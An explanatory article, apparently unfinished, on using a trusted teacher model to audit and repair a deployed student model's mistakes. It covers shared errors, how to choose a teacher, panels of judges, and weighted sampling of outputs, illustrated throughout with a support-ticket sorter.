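# Teacher-student error correction for AI systems: using a reference model to find and repair a deployed model's mistakes

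## What teacher-student error correction is

Teacher-student error correction is a procedure for finding and repairing the mistakes of a deployed AI model, called the student. The teacher, which the operator trusts more, checks a sample of the student's real inputs and outputs and flags the outputs it rejects. The operator then uses the flagged cases to repair the student, either by retraining it or by attaching a small component that catches similar inputs. The teacher can be a larger model, a program that checks answers against a rule, or a person.

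The main reason for using a separate teacher and student is cost. The student handles every input, so it usually has to be small and fast. The teacher may be far too slow or expensive to run on every input but still affordable on a sample. People could check the student's outputs instead, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that models are cheap, fast and available in quantity, while human annotators are not.

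Suppose a company uses a small model to sort customer support tickets into queues such as billing, technical faults and account access. The model sorts most tickets correctly, but nobody has time to reread them all to find the mistakes. The company therefore uses a larger model to review a sample.

### The loop

The work runs in this order:

1. The student runs. It sorts tickets as usual, and the company records each ticket with the queue it went to.
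2. The teacher evaluates a sample of the record. This step is the audit. For each ticket the teacher either accepts or rejects the student's queue, or names a queue of its own, which a script then compares with the student's.
3. The disagreements become the error set. Every ticket that the teacher rejected or sorted differently goes in. A careful operator then has a person or an independent check decide who was right, which is called adjudication, and throws out the cases where the student was.
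4. The operator repairs the student with the error set.
5. The operator tests the repaired student on tickets that played no part in the repair. The test looks for old errors that survived and also for regressions, meaning tickets that the student sorted correctly before the repair and sorts wrongly after it.

A repaired student still makes mistakes, so the loop can start again. Software can now run much of a cycle like this without people. For example, *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a small language model's failures in production to retrain it.

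### Correct cases, errors and three requirements

Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe the loop mathematically. While the student runs, it generates a set S of recorded states. Each state is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, that combines relevant information about the input, the student's internal signals and its output. For the ticket sorter, a state could hold the numbers the model computes internally from the ticket and its score for each queue. A state need not describe the student completely, and S need not cover everything the student does. The operator of an image classifier, for instance, may care only about images of one known class.

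The teacher then evaluates the inputs and outputs behind these states. Wherever the student's output differs from the teacher's for the same input, the procedure registers an error and puts the state into a set Y. Everything left in S forms the set M, the cases that count as correct. The repair has to meet three requirements:

- The student stops making the errors in Y.
- The student keeps its existing skills on the inputs behind M.
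- The repair is reversible, so that the student can "unlearn" it through a change to only a fraction of its parameters.

The first requirement alone is easy to meet, for example by blocking every output, but the second rules that out. The third is less familiar from ordinary retraining, where an operator can return to the old model only if they kept a copy. Tyukin and colleagues aim to meet all three with a corrector, a small add-on that recognises states like those in Y and changes or blocks the output without changing the student's weights.

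These definitions compare the student's answers with the teacher's, not with the correct ones, so Y contains the cases where the two disagree and M the cases where they agree. If both send a refund request to technical faults, that ticket is in M, and the requirement to keep existing skills preserves the mistake. The teacher doesn't have to be the better system, because Tyukin and colleagues leave the assignment of roles outside their framework and allow an arbitrary choice. Whether Y can accurately be called "errors" therefore depends on how good the teacher is and which mistakes it makes.

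### Disagreement and error

For any one case the student is right or wrong, and so is the teacher. That gives four combinations.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | They agree. A correct output goes into M. | They disagree. A correct output goes into Y: a false alarm. |
| **Student wrong** | They disagree. A real error goes into Y, with the right answer attached. | If they give the same wrong answer, they agree and the error goes into M: a shared error. If they give different wrong answers, they disagree and the error goes into Y, with a wrong answer attached. |

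An operator who runs an audit doesn't know the true answers, so they can only sort cases by whether the student and teacher agree. Some of the agreements are errors that both models made, and a disagreement may be the teacher's error rather than the student's.

A student that disagrees with its teacher is sometimes right, and these false alarms are common enough to measure. *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (2026) studies small models that learn from a large one to mark water in images, pixel by pixel. The teacher labels 89.2% of pixels correctly. To test whether a student's differences from the teacher are only copying mistakes, the study counts how often the student matches the true map on the pixels where the two differ. If that share is above half, the student is right more often than the teacher on those pixels, and an operator who treated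 them as the student's errors would make the student worse.

Two rates describe how far an operator can trust the flags. The detection rate is the share of the student's errors that the teacher flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the teacher flags. Research on language models as judges uses the medical terms specificity and sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines specificity as the probability that a judge rejects an incorrect output, which is the detection rate, and sensitivity as the probability that it accepts a correct one, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. To estimate either rate, the operator needs a calibration set, meaning cases that people have labelled and the teacher has judged.

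One rate without the other is worthless. A teacher that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, and an audit with it makes any student look perfect. A teacher that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The two rates combine with the student's true accuracy, a, to give the share of outputs that the operator should expect the teacher to flag:

share flagged = (1 − a) × detection rate + a × false-alarm rate

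Even when the number of flags equals the number of errors, the teacher may have missed some errors and flagged some correct outputs. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge that has a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose this judge is the teacher and audits 1,000 outputs from a student that is right 75% of the time. It flags 175 of the student's 250 errors and 75 of its 750 correct outputs. That makes 250 flags, the same as the number of errors, but 75 of the flags are false and 75 errors are missed.

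In the bottom right cell of the table, student and teacher are both wrong. On a yes-or-no task, this means they gave the same answer, but when there are more than two possible answers, they can give different wrong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. Across 71 models on questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with roughly 13% by chance.

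So in 40% to 58% of these double failures, an audit would still register a disagreement. The flag is correct because the student did err, but the teacher's answer is also wrong and can't be used as a replacement. A corrector that holds back doubtful tickets for a person to read needs only a correct flag. Retraining the student on the teacher's answers would teach it to send these tickets to a different wrong queue.

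Shared errors are worse because the audit cannot detect them. Researchers knew about this gap early on. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers, malware detectors and self-driving models without hand-made labels by running several models with the same function on the same input. If one car's model steers left and the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong. They acknowledged that the technique cannot find a mistake that all the models make, but thought such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

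That reassurance does not hold for today's language models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when different companies built them on different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models fail the same question, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The operator also cannot work out how many errors the two systems share from their accuracy alone. Gorbett and colleagues study two models that judge the same fixed claims, and they call it false agreement when both accept a false one. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model also makes every mistake the better one makes, the figure is 5%. False agreement is ten times as common in the second case,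 although each model's error rate is the same. Gorbett and colleagues add that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

A disagreement-based loop cannot by itself correct errors that the student and teacher share. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018) write that "nothing happens" when the two give the same answer. For errors that a whole group of systems makes together, they propose an "ultimate auditor" from outside the group. This could be a qualified person, a special audit system with additional skills, or the real consequences of the decisions. In the ticket example, a customer who writes again because the wrong department replied is such an auditor.

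### Why the student does not check itself

Teacher-student correction relies on feedback from outside the student. In intrinsic self-correction, which would be cheaper to run, the same model generates, criticises and revises an answer without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this from revision with external signals, such as search results, test runs, people or other models, and warns that gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

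The best-known evidence that an outside view helps comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning. For each question, Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as one minus the ratio of accuracy after an error in the model's own reply to accuracy after the same error in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means roughly that the models recovered from an error in their own text little more than a third as often as from the same error in the user's message. Missing knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the models did correct the error when it came from the user. Tsui traces the gap to the usual training collections of example conversations, which contain almost no replies where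 the speaker corrects an error partway through. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%.

The figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in deployment. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, showed a small or even negative blind spot.

They are not free of the problem, though. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for real software faults and then rate whether the patches were correct, with the software's tests as the ground truth. When a model saw its patch in a fresh context, as something a user had pasted in, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same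 reply that produced it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation. The inflated ratings went mostly to the broken patches. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

There is little evidence that a second copy of the student, in a fresh session, would work as a teacher. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and had one model review them under different conditions. Reviews were scored on F1, which combines how many of the errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session and 27.1% for a single ordinary self-review. The experiment was too small to show whether the fresh session was better than the single self-review.

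A fresh session also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a useful teacher has to know something that the student does not. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring errors as outside input, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors. Some of the errors they missed may be ones they could not have recognised in any setting. If the ticket sorter has never learned that a product name refers to a payment plan, a copy of it will send the same tickets to the same wrong queue, and the audit will record agreement.

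### Distillation and human labels

Operators can also improve a student by distillation, which trains it to imitate a teacher's outputs whether or not the student was wrong. *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks* describes a common form, in which training moves the student's probabilities for the possible answers closer to the teacher's on each training input.

In correction by human labels, people read the student model's outputs, mark the wrong ones and supply the right answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a classroom trial in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages that the tutoring model LearnLM had drafted for pupils. The tutors flagged factual errors in five messages, one of which needed only one digit changed.

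## Choosing the teacher

A teacher is useful only if it is right in cases where the student is wrong, and the operator should be able to explain why it would be right in those cases. The teacher may be a larger model, or it may have more computing time, better tools, or information that the student lacks. For some tasks, it can be an ordinary program that runs a check with a definite result. Operators can combine these approaches, but each has its own drawbacks and can miss certain kinds of mistake.

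### What gives a teacher its advantage

A larger model is the obvious choice because it takes the least work to set up, since the operator only has to write a prompt. It has usually also learned more from its training text, including the product names and odd phrasings that a small ticket sorter gets wrong. But among the best models, price rises much faster than quality. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, lists scores and costs from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57.3 at a cost of $1.01, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.1 at $4, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.6 at $26.54. Fable scored 2.5 points higher than Astra but cost more than six times as much. If an audit's costs follow the same pattern, an operator who chooses Astra over Fable can check six times as many tickets for the same money.

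A high score on one kind of test may not carry over to another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing out its answers. The models ranked in almost the same order in both formats, so a multiple-choice test is a reasonable way to shortlist teachers, though its scores are a poor estimate of how often they will be right in written answers.

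It is easy to give the same model more computing time to reason before it answers, but this doesn't always make it more accurate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals experts preferred, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model they tried that improved with more effort in both versions of the task.

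Tools and memory can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model run with two different sets of software on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with software that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Judging a single ticket needs no such memory, so the gap would probably be smaller in a ticket audit. Still, the teacher includes the prompt, tools and memory as well as the model, so changing the prompt or the tools creates a new teacher with new error rates.

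The teacher can also have information that the student lacks. For a support ticket, this might be the company's routing guide, the customer's payment history, or a record of which department solved the problem. A smaller model with the right document may do better than a larger one without it. But access to documents doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* cites work by Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time even though they looked up sources first.

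Extra information also creates a problem for the repair. Suppose a customer writes only "I can't log in", and the teacher has a payment record showing that the account is suspended over an unpaid bill. The teacher correctly chooses billing. But the student receives only the message, and most people who write it have forgotten a password. Training the student on this case would teach it to guess. It would be better to give the student the payment record as well.

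A deterministic check avoids many of these difficulties. A program can run code against tests, recompute a total or look up whether an order number exists. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't share the misconceptions that a teacher and student can both learn from similar training text. However, it can only test what somebody has written down. A patch can pass every test and still break something that nobody tested, and no simple rule can decide whether an angry message about a late refund and a crashing app belongs in billing. Where such a check exists, it makes sense to run it first and leave the remaining cases to a model.

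### Speed, privacy and terms of use

A slow teacher is rarely a problem in an audit, which can run overnight. It becomes a problem if the teacher has to approve outputs before they take effect, because the customer then waits for both models.

Privacy can rule out a teacher. Support tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes card numbers, and the company may have promised its customers not to share these with outside firms. The company can remove personal details before sending the tickets, but this may also remove information the teacher needs. It can also use its own machines to run an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, though this teacher will usually be somewhat weaker.

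Terms of use matter most when the operator plans to retrain the student. Large providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Whether a ticket sorter competes with a general-purpose assistant depends on the contract's wording. The operator should settle this before the audit, because removing the influence of forbidden training data afterwards may mean going back to the old student. Using the teacher's verdicts only to choose which tickets a person should read is less likely to break the terms than training on its answers, but the operator should still check.

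### Why accuracy is not enough

Even an accurate teacher misses the errors it shares with the student, and Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how many there are. The formula covers only false claims that both models judge. Of these claims, p1 is the share that the first model accepts, p2 is the share that the second accepts, and FA (false agreement) is the share that both accept.

In this formula, an error rate of 10% means that the model accepts one in ten false claims. It is easy to use the model's overall error rate by mistake, but that rate also counts the true claims that the model rejects.

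To derive the formula, give each model an indicator that equals 1 when the model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The averages of the two indicators are p1 and p2. Their product equals 1 only when both models accept, so the average of the product is FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = FA − p1·p2

An indicator with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

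FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the models' errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap from failing on the same claims. FA is at most min(p1, p2), because two models cannot both accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts alone.

With error rates of 10% for the student and 5% for the teacher, the formula gives 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if they fully overlap. Dividing these figures by the student's 10% shows that the teacher misses 5% of the student's errors in the first case and 50% in the second. So a teacher that correctly rejects 95% of false claims may detect between 50% and 95% of the student's errors. This range does not cover cases where the two tend to err on different claims.

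The formula fills in the values between these extremes. The last row of the table shows a better teacher for comparison.

| False claims the teacher accepts | Correlation with the student's errors | False claims both accept | Student's errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% | 78% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 5% | 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.9% | 81% |

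The correlation between the student's and teacher's errors cannot reach 1 here because the student makes more errors, some of which the teacher does not make. Halving the teacher's error rate helps slightly more than cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, if the correlation stays the same when the teacher improves.

The same algebra works for any task where each model is either right or wrong, including sorting tickets. But with more than two queues, the formula also counts tickets that the two models send to different wrong queues, and the audit does catch those tickets.

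### A teacher from another family

The standard advice for reducing shared errors is to pick a teacher from a different model family, meaning a different developer's line of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used five datasets, ranging from simple factual statements to film reviews, for a total of 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. For this comparison, they classified claims using a probe for each model, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

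With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement barely differed, at 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator's choice of the two specific models matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

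One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest depends on the two error rates. Also, two of the five families in the sample had only one model each. These two models could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed pairs had about one percentage point less false agreement with the first probe and no less with the second.

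These results are for probes, but most teachers give their verdicts in writing. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the written verdicts to accept claims as often as the probes did, their errors were about as correlated as the first probe's (0.25 compared with 0.28). Changing the model family is therefore unlikely to do much more for written verdicts than for probes, though this result doesn't settle the question.

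Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more wrong answers, but accuracy matters more. Across their 71 models, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the 60% average rate of shared wrong answers. Their regression implies a rate of about 74% when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, even if they come from different companies. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

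Nobody has established why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging on similar internal representations, and they cite work showing that one model's representations can be translated into another's. Accurate models may also miss only the hard questions, many of which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar overlap in numerical estimates. They point out that similar training text, peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce it. Whatever the cause, an operator who upgrades both student and teacher should expect the remaining errors to overlap more than before.

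### Checking for contradictions

Measuring false agreement requires labels showing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without them. The operator pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks each model about both claims separately. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If the student and teacher each accept both claims, they share an error. The proportion of pairs on which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is therefore a minimum for false agreement.

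The check misses every case in which one of the models flips the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A flip involves no contradiction, so it looks just like a correct answer. In one example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check confirms those 6 as errors. It misses the other 4, where at least one model rejects the true claim.

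For written verdicts, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could certify 2% to 11% without labels.

For the ticket sorter, the two claims could be "this ticket belongs in billing" and "this ticket belongs in a queue other than billing". If neither model knows that a certain product name refers to a payment plan, both will reject the first claim and accept the second. Their answers are consistent but wrong, so the check misses the error. The claims in each pair also have to contradict each other. A ticket that reports two problems may belong in two queues, in which case both claims are true and a model that accepts both hasn't made a mistake.

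The contradiction check is therefore useful for ruling out a candidate before anyone pays for labels. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that a candidate is suitable, because models trained to answer such pairs consistently will score close to zero however many errors they share.

### Panels of several teachers

A panel of teachers is a possible remedy for shared error, but averaging their answers can remove only the error that varies from one attempt to the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether mistakes cancel out when enough judges vote, using 15 open-weight models and 529 estimation questions, where the aim is to get within the right order of magnitude. From 2.51 million answers, they split each model's error on a question into this varying part and a part that recurs every time the model answers that question.

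The recurring part made up about 91% of the variance in errors for the typical model. As a result, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of just 1.7%. Without the recurring part, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%. A formula for the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth makes the same point:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

The correlation ρ between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when both came from a single model, so thirty such answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. When the answers came from different models, ρ was 0.591, and thirty were worth about 1.65.

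Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model by itself. Three rounds of debate, in which the models saw one another's answers and revised their own, shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the recurring error unchanged. An operator reading the nearly unanimous final answers might have mistaken agreement for accuracy.

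These were fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and estimating quantities is an unusual task. But stronger models used as judges show a similar pattern. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

A panel can still be useful if the operator flags every output that any member rejects. An error then goes undetected only if every teacher misses it, though false alarms also add up. If an operator can afford either a second teacher or a better one, the evidence favours the better one. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to detect shared errors from two models' internal activity, and found that it worked no better than one that read only the stronger source. Ordinary probes for truth outperformed both classifiers.

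### Questions the teacher cannot answer

To test how well an imperfect model grades others, Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, and marked the other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer that both gave counted as correct. This overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own provider. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a right answer counted as wrong if the judge had answered the question incorrectly.

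Checking an answer is much easier than finding it in some tasks, but not in ticket sorting. Checking whether billing is the right queue requires working out where the ticket belongs. A teacher that can't sort a certain kind of ticket therefore can't audit the student's sorting of it either. It will miss errors it shares with the student and flag some correct answers as wrong.

A reference answer changes this, because the teacher then only has to compare two texts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* used a model to grade free-text legal answers against answers that people had written and experts had reviewed. Its ranking of the 15 models closely matched the ranking from human experts who graded blind, which is encouraging because none of the tested models did well on those questions. But ranking models is easier than auditing one, because grading mistakes on single answers can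 average out in a ranking but remain in an error set. Live tickets also come without reference answers. The nearest substitute is a routing guide, which helps only with the kinds of ticket its writers thought of.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

Teachers are weakest where even experts struggle to say what a right answer is. TASTE, the test of research proposals, is the clearest recent example. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score the proposals again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher about which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. In August 2026, models agreed about 41% to 60% of the time. Fable 5 scored highest, and several otherwise very strong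 models scored close to chance.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to biases that would also distort an audit. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected.

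With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models is weak evidence of which is better. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens.

The researchers' own disagreement matters at least as much when choosing a teacher. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. If an operator's staff disagree that often about which queue a ticket belongs in, they have no standard for ranking teachers and need to write clearer rules first.

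### Comparing two candidates

Accuracy figures and model lineage can shorten the list of candidates, but the operator has to choose based on how each candidate handles this particular student's errors. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating every pairing of model and judge on cases with known answers. The operator can compare two candidates on one labelled sample as follows.

1. Draw outputs at random from the student's record, and have people label them without seeing either candidate's verdict. Continue until the sample contains enough student errors to compare, ideally a hundred or more. Don't top it up with errors that one candidate found, because that candidate would then seem to catch everything.
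2. Fix each candidate's full set-up, including the prompt, documents, tools and reasoning effort. Run both on every case, in the format that the audit will use. If the teacher chooses between two answers, run each case in both orders.
3. Work out each candidate's detection rate on the outputs the student got wrong and its false-alarm rate on those it got right.
4. Sort the student's errors into those that both candidates flag, those that only one flags and those that neither flags.
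5. If the teacher's answers will serve as training data, count how often its own answer is right when it correctly flags an error.
6. Compare the cost per real error found, including the time that people will spend on false alarms.

Suppose a sample of 500 outputs contains 100 student errors, and two candidates produce these results:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Student errors flagged (of 100) | 70 | 80 |
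| Errors that only this candidate flags | 8 | 18 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 400) | 8 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 90% | 67% |

B catches more errors but raises five times as many false alarms. If a person reads every flag, B is probably the better choice, since the 32 extra false alarms only add some reading time. If the flags go straight into training, A is safer, because a third of B's flags would be wrong.

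B's lead in detection is also less certain than it looks. The candidates differ on only 26 of the errors, of which B caught 18 and A caught 8. If they were equally good at detection, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in thirteen. The operator should label more cases before paying much more for B.

Both candidates flag 62 of the errors and neither flags 12. Finding those 12 would take a teacher with another source of knowledge, such as the record of which department solved the problem.

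The comparison is valid only for the student as it was when the sample was drawn. If the operator picks A and the repair fixes all 70 errors that A flags, the remaining 30 are the ones that A missed. A second audit with A could then find almost no errors, even though the student still makes nearly a third of its old mistakes. B flagged 18 of those 30, so it is a good teacher for the second round even if A was the right choice for the first.

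## Sampling the student's outputs and comparing them with the teacher's

When a teacher can check only a sample of the student's outputs, the operator has to decide which ones to include. Tyukin and colleagues faced this choice when they tried their method on street video, using a small, fast student to look for pedestrians and a much larger network as the teacher. Each frame produced 400,000 image patches, and the teacher needed 0.01 seconds to classify each one, so a single frame would have taken it 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour. The shorter of their two test videos, at 435 frames, would have taken about 20 days.

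When the student reported a pedestrian where there was none, the error was still easy to audit because there were far fewer reports than patches. A missed pedestrian could be in any of the other patches. To narrow the search, Tyukin and colleagues lowered the score at which the student reports a pedestrian from 0 to −0.3 and sent the teacher only the patches that passed. These included pedestrians that the student had nearly reported, along with many patches that showed something else. Even a perfect teacher could not have caught a missed pedestrian that scored below −0.3, because it never received the patch.

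The choice of sample limits which errors an audit can find and determines whether the operator can estimate the student's overall error rate.

### Which outputs to audit

The simplest method is to sample at random, so that every output has the same chance of selection. The share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the student's error rate, and the sample can turn up kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. But the teacher spends most of its time on correct outputs, and rare cases hardly appear. A type that accounts for one in every 1,000 tickets will appear about once in a sample of 1,000.

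The operator can usually find more errors for the same money by auditing the outputs that the student was least sure of. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, use a simple measure for yes-or-no tasks. If p is the probability of "yes", averaged over several models, then

difficulty = 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the models become certain either way. For a task with many possible answers, such as sorting tickets, the gap between the student's two highest scores would serve the same purpose. This approach misses confident errors. If the ticket sorter has learned to connect a product name with the wrong queue, it may give that queue a high score every time.

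Some errors are so serious that the operator wants to check every case where they could occur. Nitarach and colleagues built a test set that includes every illicit case from a set of simulated bank transactions, of which only 0.12% involve money laundering. Their sample of 3,753 contains all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 legitimate ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about five illicit ones. They could pick out the illicit transactions because the simulated data came with correct labels. Live data has no such labels, so an operator has to select on something visible at the time, such as the word "fraud" in a ticket or a queue that the student rarely chooses.

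Customer complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal errors that the student and teacher share. But customers complain about only some mistakes. If a ticket goes to the wrong department and somebody there answers it anyway, the customer may never notice. The operator doesn't know what share of errors leads to a complaint, so it can't estimate the error rate from complaints alone. A better design is to audit every ticket that drew a complaint and a random sample of the rest.

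### Correcting the error rate from a targeted sample

Targeted samples can badly distort a measurement. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, studied a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries and uses a model to make the final judgment on whether each query fits its question. They compared the judge's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random cases but 0.04 on 234 cases drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged, so the targeted sample alone would have made the judge seem useless.

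An example shows how the distortion arises and how to remove it. Suppose a student produces 10,000 outputs. It has low confidence in 1,000 of them, of which 300 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 9,000, of which 180 are wrong. That makes 480 errors in total, a true error rate of 4.8%. The operator can audit only 500 outputs, and for simplicity the teacher makes no mistakes.

A random sample of 500 outputs would contain about 24 errors. If the operator instead audits 400 unsure outputs and 100 confident ones, they can expect 120 errors among the unsure outputs and 2 among the confident ones, about five times as many in total. But the 24.4% error rate in this sample is also about five times the student's overall error rate.

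To repair the estimate, the operator weights each error by the inverse of its output's chance of entering the sample. An unsure output had a chance of 400 in 1,000, so each error found there counts as 2.5 errors. A confident output had a chance of 100 in 9,000, so each error found there counts as 90:

estimated errors = 120 × 2.5 + 2 × 90 = 480

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Averaged over many samples, it gives the right total if every output had some chance of selection and the operator knows that chance.

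Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Here two confident errors account for more than a third of the total. If the operator had happened to find four instead, the estimated rate would rise from 4.8% to 6.6%. The table compares four ways to allocate the same 500 checks. The standard error in the last column is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

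| Outputs audited | Errors found on average | Error rate without weights | Error rate with weights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 24 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.9 points |
| 400 unsure, 100 confident | 122 | 24.4% | 4.8% | 1.3 points |
| 150 unsure, 350 confident | 52 | 10.4% | 4.8% | 0.7 points |
| 500 unsure | 150 | 30.0% | cannot be estimated | – |

An operator who mainly wants material for the repair should put most of the checks into the unsure outputs. One who also wants to know the error rate would do better to split the checks 150 and 350, which finds twice as many errors as a random sample and estimates the rate more precisely. Auditing only unsure outputs finds the most errors, but no weighting can make the estimated rate account for the 180 errors that could not be selected.

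The correction matters most when the cases of interest are rare. A third of the money-laundering test set is illicit, so a model that flags every transaction as illicit is right 33.3% of the time. On the full data it would be right 0.123% of the time, and weighting recovers that figure. Nitarach and colleagues tested seven language models whose unweighted precision, the share of their flags that were right, was 32% to 34%. With weights, all seven did about as well as flagging everything. The prompts may partly explain this result, because they did not mark which transaction the model had to judge.

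The same method works for deciding which audited cases people should check. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had 998 answers and enough human time to label 400. They labelled all 167 answers on which their automatic grader disagreed with at least one of three other graders, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831, so each of those 233 represented about 3.6 answers. An operator who copies this design gets a human verdict on every disagreement and some chance of finding errors where the graders agree.

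### Getting a verdict from the teacher

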